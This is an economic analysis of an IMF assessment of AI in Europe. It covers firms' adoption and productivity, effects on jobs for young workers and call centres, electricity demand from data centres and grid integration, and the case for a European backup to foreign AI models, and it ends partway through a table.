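The main reason the ECB finds more AI use than Eurostat is probably the question each asks firms. Eurostat asks about specific technologies, such as software that analyses written language. The ECB counts any use, including pilot projects, so a firm where one accountant sometimes asks a chatbot about tax rules would count as using AI. Differences in the samples can't explain the gap, because the ECB includes firms with fewer than ten employees, which use AI less.

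Among large firms, 87 percent use some AI, compared with 60 percent of very small ones, but the share of significant users is 7 percent overall and hardly varies with size. Being large therefore seems to help firms start using AI, but not use it intensively. Significant use varies more by country, and almost one in five Dutch and Belgian firms are significant users.

Europe trails the United States in using generative AI at work, even though a larger share of its adults have used the technology. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses surveys of workers and firms to document large differences in adoption. An important part of these differences comes from the make-up of each country's workforce and the kinds of firms it has. Management matters too, as workers use AI more where their employers encourage it.

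#### What holds firms back

Cette and colleagues compared AI use with the obstacles that firms reported in 24 industries and 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025. They grouped the obstacles into three kinds:

- Mismatch: the firm lacks data or expertise, its systems are incompatible with AI, or it sees no use for AI.
- Cost.
- Legal uncertainty and worries about privacy and ethics.

Firms used AI least where mismatch was most common, and this link grew stronger over the period. The link with cost weakened, which fits the fall in AI prices. The link with legal and ethical worries also weakened, which suggests that regulation may hold firms back less than the German survey behind the IMF's calculations implied. But the ECB's respondents still named data, privacy and ethical concerns more often than any other barrier except a lack of AI skills.

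Cette and colleagues warn that cause and effect could run the other way. A firm may discover that its customer records are in the wrong format only when it tries AI, and it will then report the problem in the survey.

They also found less AI use in industries with many very young workers or many over 50, and more in industries where most workers are aged 25 to 49. The pattern is weaker in industries highly exposed to AI. An ageing workforce may therefore slow adoption in Europe, but mostly in industries where AI has fewer uses.

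### Productivity in firms that use AI

Economists normally measure a firm's productivity from its accounts, but accounts arrive late. The ECB researchers' accounting data were incomplete from 2023 onwards, so the usable data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

Ferrando and colleagues therefore built a substitute from survey answers. They counted a firm's productivity as rising if, over the past three or six months, its turnover had grown without extra staff or stayed the same with fewer staff. They left firms whose turnover and staff had both grown out of the comparison, since the answers don't show which grew faster. The measure is crude, but it follows productivity in the wider economy fairly well. The share of firms with rising productivity fell to 21 percent in 2020, during the pandemic, and peaked at 43 percent in 2022.

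On average, firms that used AI were no more likely to have become more productive than similar firms that didn't. AI users did better only in information technology and research, where occasional users did about as well as heavy ones. If AI caused the improvement, heavy users should have gained more, though the easiest uses may bring most of the benefit. Alternatively, well-run technology firms may have been both growing faster and more inclined to try AI.

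Turnover also rises when a firm raises its prices. Firms making significant use of AI expected to raise prices by 0.85 percentage points more over the next year than non-users did. Some of the apparent productivity gain could therefore reflect higher prices, although better products might justify them.

Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues found similar results in a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Inklaar (2026), in *Productiviteitswinst door AI op microniveau levert nog geen macrowonder op*, reports that almost 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent of those saw no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years.

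The executives nevertheless expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under 0.5 percent a year. If they meant output per worker, that is close to the IMF's estimate, which works out at about 0.4 percent a year once investment has caught up. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but executives who have seen no gain so far may not be good at predicting future gains.

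Two other results are more favourable to AI. Ferrando and colleagues cite a study of France by Calvino and Fontanelli, in which firms that developed their own AI were significantly more productive than others, while firms that bought it were not. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found faster productivity growth in recent years in industries that use more AI, but they don't claim that AI was the cause. French firms able to build their own AI were probably well ahead of their competitors before they started, and the same problem affects comparisons between industries.

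### What workers gain in trials

A randomised trial avoids this problem. Researchers give AI to randomly chosen workers and compare them with the rest. If the groups are large enough, they will otherwise be similar, so any consistent difference in their work can be attributed to AI.

Inklaar, an economist at the University of Groningen, collected the main results. In a trial by Noy and Zhang, ChatGPT cut the time for professional writing tasks by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. In online retail, Fang and colleagues found that chatbots increased sales by 16 percent. Programmers at Google needed 21 percent less time for a task with AI.

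The largest set of trials in software took place at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined the results for 4,867 developers. Those who had an assistant that suggested code as they typed completed 26 percent more tasks. Despite the large sample, the standard error is 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 6 and 46 percent.

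In some trials, people performed worse with AI. In early 2025, the research organisation METR asked experienced open-source developers to do real tasks in software they already knew. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed they had been faster. Consultants at the Boston Consulting Group did worse when they used AI for tasks that were beyond the models of 2023.

AI has improved a lot since then, so METR's 19 percent isn't a reliable guide to current tools. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant because many estimates, including the three hours a week that euro area workers report saving, rely on people's own reports of how much time AI saves them.

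Trials and records of ordinary work also give different results on who benefits. In most trials, the least experienced workers gained most, perhaps because AI passed on some of what their better colleagues knew. But Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Less experienced programmers used AI more, but only experienced ones became more productive.

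Both findings could be right. In a trial, someone usually chooses a task that suits the tool and checks the result. In an ordinary job, a programmer has to decide what to ask for and notice when the answer is wrong, which takes experience. If that explains the difference, the trials overstate how much AI will help beginners.

### From code to finished software

Firms sell finished products, not the individual tasks that go into them. The difference is best seen in software, because developers record nearly every step of their work and have used several generations of AI tools.

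Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who had started using which tool, and matched each new AI user with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. A comparison with apparent non-users at the time would have been unreliable, since many of them might have been using AI privately.

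The coding tools fall into three generations: autocomplete, which suggests the next piece of code; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that take on a whole task and work alone. Autocomplete increased the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40 percent. The increase reached 140 percent with the first kind of agent and 180 percent with both kinds.

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards a finished program:

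| Stage of the work | Output after adopting all three tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions made ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with weak links, the same idea economists use to argue against explosive growth. AI writes code very fast, but people still have to review it, decide what belongs in the product and prepare the release.

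The strength of the effect depends on how easily one input can replace another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs are like buses and drivers, and an extra bus is useless without someone to drive it. The researchers estimate a value of 0.25, which is close to that. For a single stage of production, with code and human review counting equally, the standard formula is:

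*output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)*

If code and review both start at 1, so does output. Doubling the code without more review raises output by 21 percent, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows why a seventeenfold increase in code can have such a modest effect. If AI could also do the reviewing, doubling both inputs would double output.

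The 0.25 describes how much the gain shrinks, but doesn't prove that human review is the reason. Other explanations are possible. AI tends to write long-winded code, which would exaggerate the gain at the start. Developers may put more improvements into each release, so counting releases would understate the gain at the end. Or AI may have led them to try experiments that they never meant to publish.

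The 30 percent could also overstate productivity, because it counts releases per developer, not per hour. Scientific American reported on studies in which developers using AI released more software but worked longer hours and spent more time fixing it afterwards.

Demirer and colleagues looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. A growing share of new apps has hardly any users. The apps may be poor, or customers may need more time to find them.

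The study leaves out programs that companies write for themselves, which is a serious gap. A Belgian insurer that uses AI to repair its claims system may save a lot of money without publishing anything.

### Why the gains hardly show in national statistics

The Dutch Ministry of Finance relied on Inklaar's article when it told parliament that AI's gains were not yet visible in figures for the whole economy. Inklaar compares the situation with the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

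The simplest reason is that most workers spend only part of their time on tasks like those in the trials. Suppose an official spends a tenth of the week writing letters and AI cuts that time by 40 percent. The official saves 4 percent of the week, but the ministry produces nothing extra if it has no other use for that time.

Only 7 percent of euro area firms use AI significantly. Suppose they all became 10 percent more productive over three years, while the rest stayed as they were. If those firms produce 7 percent of the economy's output, productivity would rise by 0.7 percent in total, or a little over 0.2 percent a year. Statistical offices often revise growth figures by that much, and the oil price can easily have a larger effect. The IMF's projection is also about 0.2 percent a year, so national statistics could look exactly as they do now even if the IMF were right.

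A large gain in one industry might not stand out either. Inklaar notes that software makes up only about 2 percent of GDP, so automating all of it would raise total output only slightly.

Some of a firm's gains also come at the expense of other firms. When a chatbot helps an online shop sell 16 percent more shoes, some of the extra sales may be ones that a rival would otherwise have made. The shop's turnover per employee rises while its rival's falls, so the economy gains much less than the shop does.

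Inklaar adds that the people using AI may not be those who would gain most from it. Its use is concentrated among workers with middle and higher wages, while less skilled workers gained most in trials. The GitHub study gives some reason to doubt this explanation, because experienced programmers were the ones who benefited in that study.

These arguments explain why a real gain might be hard to see, but they could also be used to defend a gain that doesn't exist. The evidence from the 1980s and 1990s can't show which is true of AI, because computers eventually raised productivity, above all in the United States, but many other technologies have disappointed. A better sign that AI is following the same path as computers would be rising productivity among firms that adopted it early, and so far the ECB sees this only in technology and research.

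### Employment and pay

Most surveys of European employers find no job losses from AI yet. In the ECB's data, firms that made significant use of AI expected their staff to grow by about 1.1 percentage points more over the next year than similar firms without AI, although the estimate is imprecise. Their wage expectations did not differ noticeably from those of other firms. In the four-country survey of executives, over 90 percent said AI had made no measurable difference to their headcount in three years, according to AI News (2026).

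ECB economists had already published an early version of this result on the bank's blog in March. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported their explanation that firms were hiring people to develop and introduce AI while carrying on with their existing work. Another possible explanation is that successful firms both hire more and buy more AI. RTÉ's *AI may be creating instead of destroying jobs for now* contrasted the ECB's result with a study by Germany's Ifo Institute, which found that more than a quarter of German firms expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years. The two findings don't contradict each other because they cover different periods, and a firm can plan to hire engineers this year but need fewer clerks in three years.

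Records of individual workers are more reliable than employers' expectations. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (September 2025) describes two studies that combined surveys of AI use with government registers. They found that some groups used AI much more than others, but it had made little immediate difference to anyone's earnings or employment. The review was written before AI agents became common, so this result may no longer hold.

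The same review describes a study of American payroll records, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other workers after generative AI spread. The researchers allowed for changes that affected a whole firm, so if a bank had cut staff of all kinds because of high interest rates, for example, those cuts would not have counted as an effect of AI.

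This rules out some other explanations but not all. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) notes that American employment in finance, information and business services has been falling since late 2022, as companies correct excessive pandemic hiring, reorganise and automate. ChatGPT was released at about the same time, while interest rates were rising steeply. If companies had hired too many junior programmers in particular, they would have cut back on them with or without AI.

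#### Young workers in Ireland

Hrynczuk, at the Irish finance department, grouped the country's sectors by their risk from AI and compared their average employment in the year to March 2024 with that in the year to March 2026.

| Sectors | Employment growth, all ages | Employment growth, ages 15 to 29 |
|---|---|---|
| High risk from AI | 1.5 percent | −4.3 percent |
| Medium risk | 6.6 percent | 7.3 percent |
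| Low risk | 5.0 percent | 5.2 percent |
| Whole economy | 4.5 percent | 2.4 percent |

Outside the high-risk sectors, young people did slightly better than everyone else, so a general shortage of jobs for the young can't explain the fall. The cause involved young workers specifically in the sectors that AI is most likely to affect.

The change was greatest in information and communication technology, where the number of workers under 30 fell by 37.5 percent between early 2023 and early 2026, while the number aged 30 to 59 rose by about 8 percent.

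The drop of more than a third in young staff need not all come from dismissals, because some workers turned 30. If the young workers of 2023 were spread evenly between the ages of 23 and 29, about 43 percent of them would have turned 30 by 2026. New graduates normally replace them. The figures are therefore consistent with firms keeping their existing staff and hiring very few beginners, which is also what one would expect if AI were taking over entry-level tasks.

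But AI is not the only possible cause. Many of Ireland's technology jobs are with American companies, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Higher interest rates also made new projects more expensive to finance, and companies under pressure often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Hrynczuk calls the results "early signals, not final conclusions".

School leavers seem to be responding to the weaker demand for junior staff. The number of applicants whose first choice was a computing or related degree fell by a fifth between 2023 and 2026, from 4,067 to 3,265, although total applications rose. If demand for junior staff recovers, Irish firms may have too few graduates to choose from.

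The Irish figures are compatible with the Dutch government's statement that unemployment is not rising faster in exposed occupations. Statisticians can usually assign unemployed people to an occupation only if they have had a job. A graduate who has never found one doesn't count as an unemployed programmer, so unemployment figures by occupation can miss the people a hiring freeze affects.

#### Call centres

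Call centres are among the first places where one would expect AI to replace workers. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the past eight quarters, most steeply in the latest. Before that, it had not fallen year on year in any quarter since 2009.

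Moving jobs to cheaper countries, the usual explanation for call centre closures in Europe, cannot easily account for this, because a job that moves from Dublin to Manila still counts in the worldwide total. A general slump in office work isn't a good explanation either. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs used to grow along with other office jobs, but since ChatGPT's release they have stalled or shrunk while the others have kept growing.

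Revelio Labs cannot rule out causes specific to call centres, such as a return to normal after the pandemic or better websites that leave customers with fewer questions. The size of the fall is at least consistent with an effect of AI. In one well-known trial, AI made call centre workers about 15 percent more productive. If every centre made the same gain and the number of calls stayed the same, the industry would need about 13 percent fewer people. The fall could be only 5.3 percent if centres were still adopting AI or had more calls to answer.

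The picture in individual countries is less clear. The Philippine outsourcing industry, which does much more than answer telephones, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). AI may even be helping it. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when AI helps people work across languages. In that case, AI could move a French call centre worker's job abroad without automating it.

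Jamaica has lost a third of its outsourcing jobs in two years, leaving about 40,000. In Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026), the head of the industry association blamed low productivity, a shortage of suitable workers and Hurricane Melissa. The hurricane struck in October 2025, so it can't explain earlier losses. An industry association also has an obvious reason to play down the threat from AI when it is looking for clients and recruits.

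In middle-income countries, only 10.8 percent of workers who leave call centres for other jobs move into technical support, software or similar roles, where typical pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These figures give little support to the IMF's hope that workers will move from jobs AI can replace to jobs it can assist, though European workers may have better access to training.

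### Experiments with whole firms

Trials can establish what AI caused, but they are usually short and cover one kind of task. Company records cover everything that thousands of firms do. Because those firms chose whether to use AI, it is harder to tell from their records what AI caused. A few researchers have avoided this problem by running experiments on entire companies.

In a study that Inklaar describes, Kim, Kim and Koning told some of 515 fast-growing start-ups how similar businesses had reorganised their work around AI. Those companies found 44 percent more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. The revenue figure may overstate the typical effect, because a handful of very successful start-ups can pull up an average. But the companies received only information, so if that made a substantial difference, not knowing how to use AI was a bigger obstacle than getting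 access to it.

The ECB ran a similar experiment on a larger scale. About 80 percent of the firms in its survey underestimated the share of their competitors that had invested in AI, by 18 percentage points on average. When researchers gave randomly chosen firms the correct figure, those firms raised their planned rate of AI investment by nearly 2 points.

These were only plans, and a manager who has just learned that competitors are ahead may promise more than the firm will deliver. Later rounds of the survey could show whether the firms carried out their plans and whether their productivity rose as a result. That would help ministers judge the IMF's 1 percent figure more than another survey of executives' expectations would.

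## Electricity demand from data centres and the limits of the grid

If European firms use AI more intensively, data centres will need more electricity. These cluster in five big cities, often far from the cheapest wind and solar power. The main concern in the Dublin paper is that demand in these cities could outgrow the grid before new power lines are ready.

Electricity's share of company costs helps to explain why an industry that uses so much electricity doesn't move to where it is cheap. Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) analysed company accounts in *Power Hungry*, an IMF working paper, and found that electricity made up 13 to 15 percent of costs at companies that mainly run data centres, but only about 1.5 percent at companies that sell AI services. If electricity cost 20 percent more, a data centre company's total costs would rise by about 3 percent and an AI company's by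 0.3 percent. Many companies would accept such an increase to be near Frankfurt's banks.

European electricity pricing gives data centres even less reason to move. The wholesale market sets one price for each bidding zone, an area in which power is treated as if it could flow freely. Germany has long been a single zone, so a data centre in Frankfurt pays the same wholesale price as one beside a wind farm on the North Sea coast.

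AI could spread data centres more widely, because a company can train a model far from its users. The IMF notes that new projects are appearing in southern Europe and the Nordic countries. But planned projects in Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, according to the news site Asianet Newsable's report on the International Energy Agency's (IEA) World Energy Outlook of November 2026. Data centres built where power is cheap can therefore still struggle to get a grid connection.

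### Measuring congestion

The Dublin paper charts congestion in electricity markets, which it defines as the daily average share of hours in which use exceeds 90 percent. A link that runs above 90 percent of capacity for six hours a day would be congested 25 percent of the time. The chart probably covers links between markets, not the cables within a city.

The measure is simple but crude. A link that runs at 89 percent all day counts as uncongested, while one that runs at 91 percent counts as congested the whole time. Heavy use isn't necessarily bad either, since an idle cable wastes money. The price difference between the two ends of a link is more informative, because it shows what one more unit of capacity would be worth.

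The European Commission estimates that grid congestion in the EU cost €5.2 billion in 2022 and could cost as much as €26 billion by 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU energy agreement targets grid bottlenecks and resilience upgrades* (2026). These figures cover congestion from all causes, not just data centres.

Connection queues show the local problem more clearly. Kuneman (2026), of the research organisation Agora Energiewende, noted in *Easing data centre integration in Europe* that queues in Europe can last seven to ten years and that Dublin already limits data centre expansion. *Grids for data centers*, Energy Central's summary of research by the energy think tank Ember, mentions queues of up to 13 years and cities where data centres use between 30 and 80 percent of the electricity.

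Kuneman's presentation is about making data centres more flexible, which is a partial solution. If a line is full for six hours a day, a data centre that postponed some of its computing during those hours could use the line for the other eighteen. This would suit training models better than running a chatbot, whose users expect an answer at once.

### Demand now and in 2030

Data centres use about 3 percent of electricity in Europe on average. In Ireland they already use 20 percent, according to La Tribune's *Towards an electricity industry regulation adapted to data centers* (2026). The rating agency Moody's forecasts that their share will reach 30 percent in Ireland and 17 percent in the Netherlands by 2035, as Robinson (2026) reported in *The European datacentre boom threatens higher energy bills unless governments intervene*.

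The IEA's November outlook projects that data centres worldwide will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) by 2030 under governments' stated policies. One TWh is roughly what 300,000 European households use in a year.

Forecasts of data centres' electricity demand in Europe start from very different estimates of current use. Bogmans and colleagues assume that data centres in the EU and Britain used 60 TWh in 2023, while an earlier IEA outlook estimated 110 TWh for the EU alone in 2022.

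| Forecast | Area | Starting point | Around 2030 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogmans and colleagues | EU and Britain | 60 TWh | 141 TWh | 81 TWh |
| IEA's 2024 outlook, extended by Bogmans and colleagues | EU | 110 TWh | 205 TWh | 95 TWh |
| ICIS, via Ember | Europe | 3 percent of demand | 4.5 percent of demand | 72 TWh |
| Sonnenseite | EU | About 80 TWh | 168 TWh | 88 TWh |

The four forecasts differ much less on the increase in data centres' electricity demand than on its total level. This is useful to grid planners, who mostly need to know the increase. But the agreement could be misleading, because all four depend on similar guesses about how AI will develop.

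The IMF's forecast may be too low. Bogmans and colleagues used data from the consultancy McKinsey, which expected in *The role of power in unlocking the European AI revolution* that European data centre capacity would grow from 10 gigawatts in 2023 to about 35 in 2030. That is a 3.5-fold increase, but electricity use in the IMF study grows only 2.4-fold. The study bases its European growth rate on Germany, France and Italy, weighted by GDP, which leaves out three of the five big clusters (London, Amsterdam and Dublin).

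More efficient AI could reduce or increase electricity demand. DeepSeek has shown that developers can get similar results with much less computing power. But cheaper AI attracts more users, and models that reason at length before answering need more computing power for each reply. Bogmans and colleagues do not predict which effect will be stronger.

It is also unclear how much of the computing will take place in Europe, since a Spanish company can use a chatbot that runs in Virginia. The EU wants to at least triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years of April 2025, but Ember found that forecasts, including the IMF's, fall short of that target. If governments support more European computing as protection against supply cuts, electricity demand will be higher than the forecasts imply.

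Many planned data centres will never be built. The IEA does not expect all the projects in places such as Denmark and Finland to go ahead, and a developer can apply for connections at several sites while intending to build at only one. Connection queues therefore exaggerate future demand, but they still cause delays because a grid operator can't easily tell which applicants are serious.

### What the extra demand does to prices

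The Dublin paper cites *Power Hungry* for the claim that risks increase when infrastructure does not keep up with demand, but it leaves out the study's price estimates, which are fairly reassuring for Europe.

Bogmans and colleagues used IMF-ENV, a model of the world economy with 25 regions and 36 industries. Firms in the model choose the cheapest mix of inputs, and prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. The model distinguishes eight ways of generating electricity, and building a new power station also requires expanding the grid. To simulate an AI boom, the researchers raised productivity in the information technology industry until its electricity use matched the forecasts. They therefore assumed the rise in demand, and used the model to calculate the rise in prices by comparing 2030 with a run without the boom.

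| Effect of AI on electricity prices by 2030 | Europe | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply can expand | 0.45 percent | 0.9 percent | 0.35 percent |
| Renewables and grid investment held back | 3.6 percent | 8.6 percent | 5.3 percent |

In the less favourable case, wind and solar power grow no faster than their average over the previous five years, and grid investment is no higher than it would have been without AI. AI would then add €3.60 to a €100 European electricity bill, instead of 45 cents, if the whole bill rose in line with the price. The grid limit matters more than the limit on renewables. When the grid can't expand, data centres get their electricity by outbidding other users, and factories that need a lot of power suffer most.

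These figures are regional averages for a whole year, and the model doesn't distinguish between cities or hours of the day. If a substation in Frankfurt has no spare capacity, a new data centre may have to wait years for a connection, however much its operator is willing to pay. The price of electricity doesn't include the cost of that wait.

The model also excludes other new sources of demand. ICIS expects electric vehicles to add 67 TWh to European demand by 2030 and electrified industry to add 80 TWh, each about as much as data centres will add. All three will rely on the same grid, so prices could rise more than the model implies, though AI would be only partly responsible.

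The simulated boom adds about 0.5 percentage points a year to world growth between 2025 and 2030, more than the roughly 0.4 points in the IMF's high-growth scenario for the world economy and the little more than 0.1 in its low-growth scenario. If AI adds as little to growth as the IMF's more cautious estimates suggest, electricity demand could also be lower, although companies may build data centres long before they earn anything from them.

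#### Would more renewables help?

The Dublin paper recommends more renewable energy to limit increases in electricity prices. In the IMF's model, subsidies for wind and solar power reduce the effect of AI on prices, but they cost between 0.3 and 0.6 percent of GDP in the countries that pay them. Paying that much to avoid a price rise of 0.45 percent would make no sense, because Europeans spend only a few percent of GDP on electricity.

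The better argument for the subsidies concerns emissions, which the Dublin paper doesn't mention. Under current policies, the AI boom raises Europe's greenhouse gas emissions in 2030 by 3.7 percent. Worldwide, the subsidies cut the additional emissions between 2025 and 2030 from 1.7 to 1.3 billion tonnes. A working paper by Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang, as described by HEC Paris, similarly found that renewables reduce emissions and exposure to gas prices but hardly change the average price of electricity.

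### Would all countries gain from integration?

The IMF does not seem to have published its electricity study, by D'Arcangelo and others, by early December 2026. The Dublin paper's claim that integration softens the effect of data centres on prices therefore rests on a single chart, which shows the results as a simple average of the 27 EU countries and as an average weighted by their electricity demand. The paper doesn't explain the model behind the results.

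In a related study, *Estonia's Energy Transition*, Rojas-Romagosa (2026), one of D'Arcangelo's co-authors, takes account of AI data centres and finds that Estonia could lower its long-term electricity prices by a third. That reduction would come from both market integration and new domestic power stations, so the study doesn't show how much integration alone would lower prices.

Europe's electricity market is already fairly integrated. The researcher Leonhard Probst told Clean Energy Wire that a system called market coupling ensures that electricity comes from wherever in Europe it is cheapest to produce, as long as there is enough transmission capacity. Cross-border trade brings benefits of €32 billion a year, and a further €4 billion remains untapped, according to *Mercati elettrici Ue, 4 miliardi di benefici ancora da sfruttare* (Cassano, 2026).

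The Dublin paper claims that "all countries would gain" from further integration, including those with cheap electricity.

#### A cable between two regions

Suppose a windy northern region uses 10 gigawatts (GW) of electricity and a southern region with a large city uses 20 GW. Each additional gigawatt comes from a more expensive power station, so the price in euros per megawatt-hour (MWh) rises with the number of gigawatts that each region generates:

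*northern price = 20 + 2 × generation*

*southern price = 20 + 4 × generation*

Without a cable, electricity costs €40 in the north and €100 in the south. New data centres then add 2 GW of demand in the south, and the price there rises to €108. A 2 GW cable brings it back to €100, because southern power stations again need to generate only 20 GW. Northern power stations now generate 12 GW, which raises the northern price to €44.

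| Effect of the cable | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Price without the cable | €40 | €108 |
| Price with the cable | €44 | €100 |
| Change for consumers, per hour | −€40,000 | +€176,000 |
| Change for power companies, per hour | +€44,000 | −€168,000 |
| Balance, per hour | +€4,000 | +€8,000 |

The cable also earns money. Each hour it carries 2,000 MWh that cost €44 per MWh in the north and sell for €100 per MWh in the south, a total difference of €112,000. This difference, called congestion income, usually goes to the grid operators.

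Both regions gain overall, as the IMF claims, provided the cable costs them no more than they get from it. But northern consumers pay 10 percent more for electricity because of data centres in another region. Half the congestion income would be enough to compensate them if the grid operator used it to reduce their bills.

The claim can fail altogether when there is a third region. Suppose a western region already sells 1 GW to the south at the southern price. When the new cable lowers that price by €8 per MWh, the west earns about €8,000 less per hour from its exports. Western consumers pay less, but western power companies lose almost all of what those consumers save, so the region as a whole is worse off.

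#### Sweden's cable to Germany

Sweden has faced the northern region's dilemma. Holmberg and Tangerås write in *International Integration of the Swedish Electricity Market* that both the government and the opposition wanted to slow construction of a new cable to Germany because it might raise Swedish prices. The two economists want Europe to develop cross-border trade further and warn against focusing on short-term national interests. But the Swedish politicians' hesitation was understandable, since voters notice their electricity bills more than power companies' profits.

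The think tank Bruegel is more open about this difficulty than the IMF. Bruegel's *Why does the EU need more integrated electricity markets?* argues for integration but warns that governments must deal with significant effects on who gains and who loses, within and between countries. The Dublin paper does not mention compensation for consumers in exporting countries.

The paper also says exporters will get steadier prices. A cable can steady prices by letting a region import electricity when its own wind drops, but it also exposes the region to problems in neighbouring markets. In another IMF working paper, *Shocked*, Cevik and Zhao (2025) found that volatility from other countries dominates the behaviour of national electricity markets in Europe, and increasingly so. This doesn't prove that prices would be steadier without trade, but a region with plenty of reliable hydropower could import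 more volatility than it gets rid of.

### The EU's new grid rules

The EU has been working on some of the IMF's recommendations. eolas Magazine's *The European year of competitiveness* reported that Ireland's government had committed to concluding the European Grids Package during its presidency. Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament have provisionally agreed on the package's two laws, but the Parliament and the Council must still approve them before they take effect.

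The first agreement, on 18 November 2026, is meant to speed up permits for electricity grids, renewable energy, storage and charging stations. Transmission lines take about ten years to complete, and permits account for more than half of that time, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on grid package* (2026). The new deadlines include three months for solar equipment, six months for separate storage facilities and two years for pumped hydropower. Grid operators would have three months to decide on connections, or six if they can justify the delay.

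Faster permits would help, but they would make little difference by 2030. Even if permits for a new power line took two years instead of more than five, the whole project could still take nearly seven. A line that a grid operator started planning in 2027 would then open in about 2033, after the period that the IMF's price projections cover.

The second agreement, which the Council of the EU's *Grids package* (2026) announced on 2 December, revises the rules for cross-border energy projects. The European Commission would prepare a long-term planning scenario every four years, with input from member states and grid operators. Countries would share a project's costs more evenly, according to who benefits. This addresses the problem in the example, where each region will pay for the cable only if it expects to gain more than it spends.

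Grid operators would also have to set aside part of their congestion income for cross-border projects that reduce congestion. The share would start at 10 percent in 2028 and rise by five percentage points a year to 30 percent in 2032. An operator that earns money from a bottleneck has little financial reason to remove it, and this requirement corrects that incentive. But money reserved for new cables can't also reduce bills in exporting regions.

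Central planning is politically sensitive. In June, energy ministers won a greater role in planning the EU's future grid after disputes with the Commission, according to Euronews' *EU energy ministers secure greater role in bloc's future power grid* (2026). The IMF also wants countries to coordinate where data centres are built, which could be even harder because governments compete for the investment.

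The Dublin paper does not discuss who should pay for the extra infrastructure. In the United States, large data centre operators are expected to pay for the power stations and grid connections their projects need, under a voluntary pledge that the White House expanded in July, HEC Paris reports. A similar rule in Europe would protect other customers from some of the cost. It would also give data centres a reason to choose places where connecting them is cheap, which wholesale prices currently don't provide within a large bidding zone.

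### Taxes and the price gap with the United States

The Dublin paper gives no source for its claim that taxes and levies explain up to 40 percent of the price gap, and it doesn't specify which years or customers the figure covers. The type of customer matters because households and large factories often pay very different taxes on electricity.

The IMF had discussed the price gap with EU officials before. Its staff wrote a note on energy market integration for the Polish presidency (IMF, 2025). An Oman Observer article about an IMF paper for finance ministers, *EU can stand up to US, China with integrated energy market*, reported that EU companies pay about twice the price for electricity that their American rivals do.

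Suppose an American company pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and a European one pays 20. If taxes and levies explain 40 percent of the gap, which is the IMF's upper limit, removing that part would lower the European price to 16 cents, still 60 percent more than the American price.

Cutting electricity taxes would work much faster than building new power lines, but it would reduce government revenue. According to the Dublin paper's public-sector note, AI may also reduce revenue from taxes on wages. Some electricity levies pay for renewable energy subsidies, which governments would have to finance another way. Lower taxes would also add no grid capacity, and cheaper electricity would encourage people to use more of it, including in the cities where the grid is already full.

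## Dependence on foreign AI, cyberattacks and financial risk

Even if Europe builds enough power lines for its data centres, much of the AI that runs in them will come from abroad. The IMF gives ministers reasoning and earlier official warnings about this dependence, cyberattacks and market swings, but no estimates. An American export order in June 2026 partly tested the argument about dependence.

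### Paying for a backup

The IMF believes that many firms would need a European alternative if they lost access to the leading American and Chinese models, but that no single firm has enough reason to pay for one in advance.

Maintaining a European alternative to American AI is an insurance problem. Suppose 1,000 European firms use the same American model, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that they lose it for a whole year. Each would then lose €1 million without the alternative and €400,000 with it. The alternative is therefore worth 5 percent of the €600,000 difference, or €30,000 a year, to each firm and €30 million a year to all of them. If it costs €20 million a year to maintain, the firms as a group should want it, but no single firm will pay that much for a benefit of €30,000.

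The firms could split the bill and pay €20,000 each. But a firm that didn't pay could still buy the alternative in a crisis, so many would refuse. Ordinary insurance wouldn't help much either, because every customer would claim at once.

A private developer could in theory maintain the alternative and recover its costs by charging high prices in a crisis. In the example, €400,000 per firm would be enough. But the developer might have few customers for 20 years before that crisis came, and governments would then be tempted to cap its prices just as it was about to recover its costs. The IMF doesn't discuss this possibility, but these obstacles make its claim that the market will not provide a backup fairly convincing.

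Whether governments should pay is a separate matter. The backup is worth its cost if

*chance of a cut-off × number of firms × loss avoided per firm > yearly cost*

and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Assumption | Expected benefit to all firms, per year | Worth €20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | €30 million | Yes |
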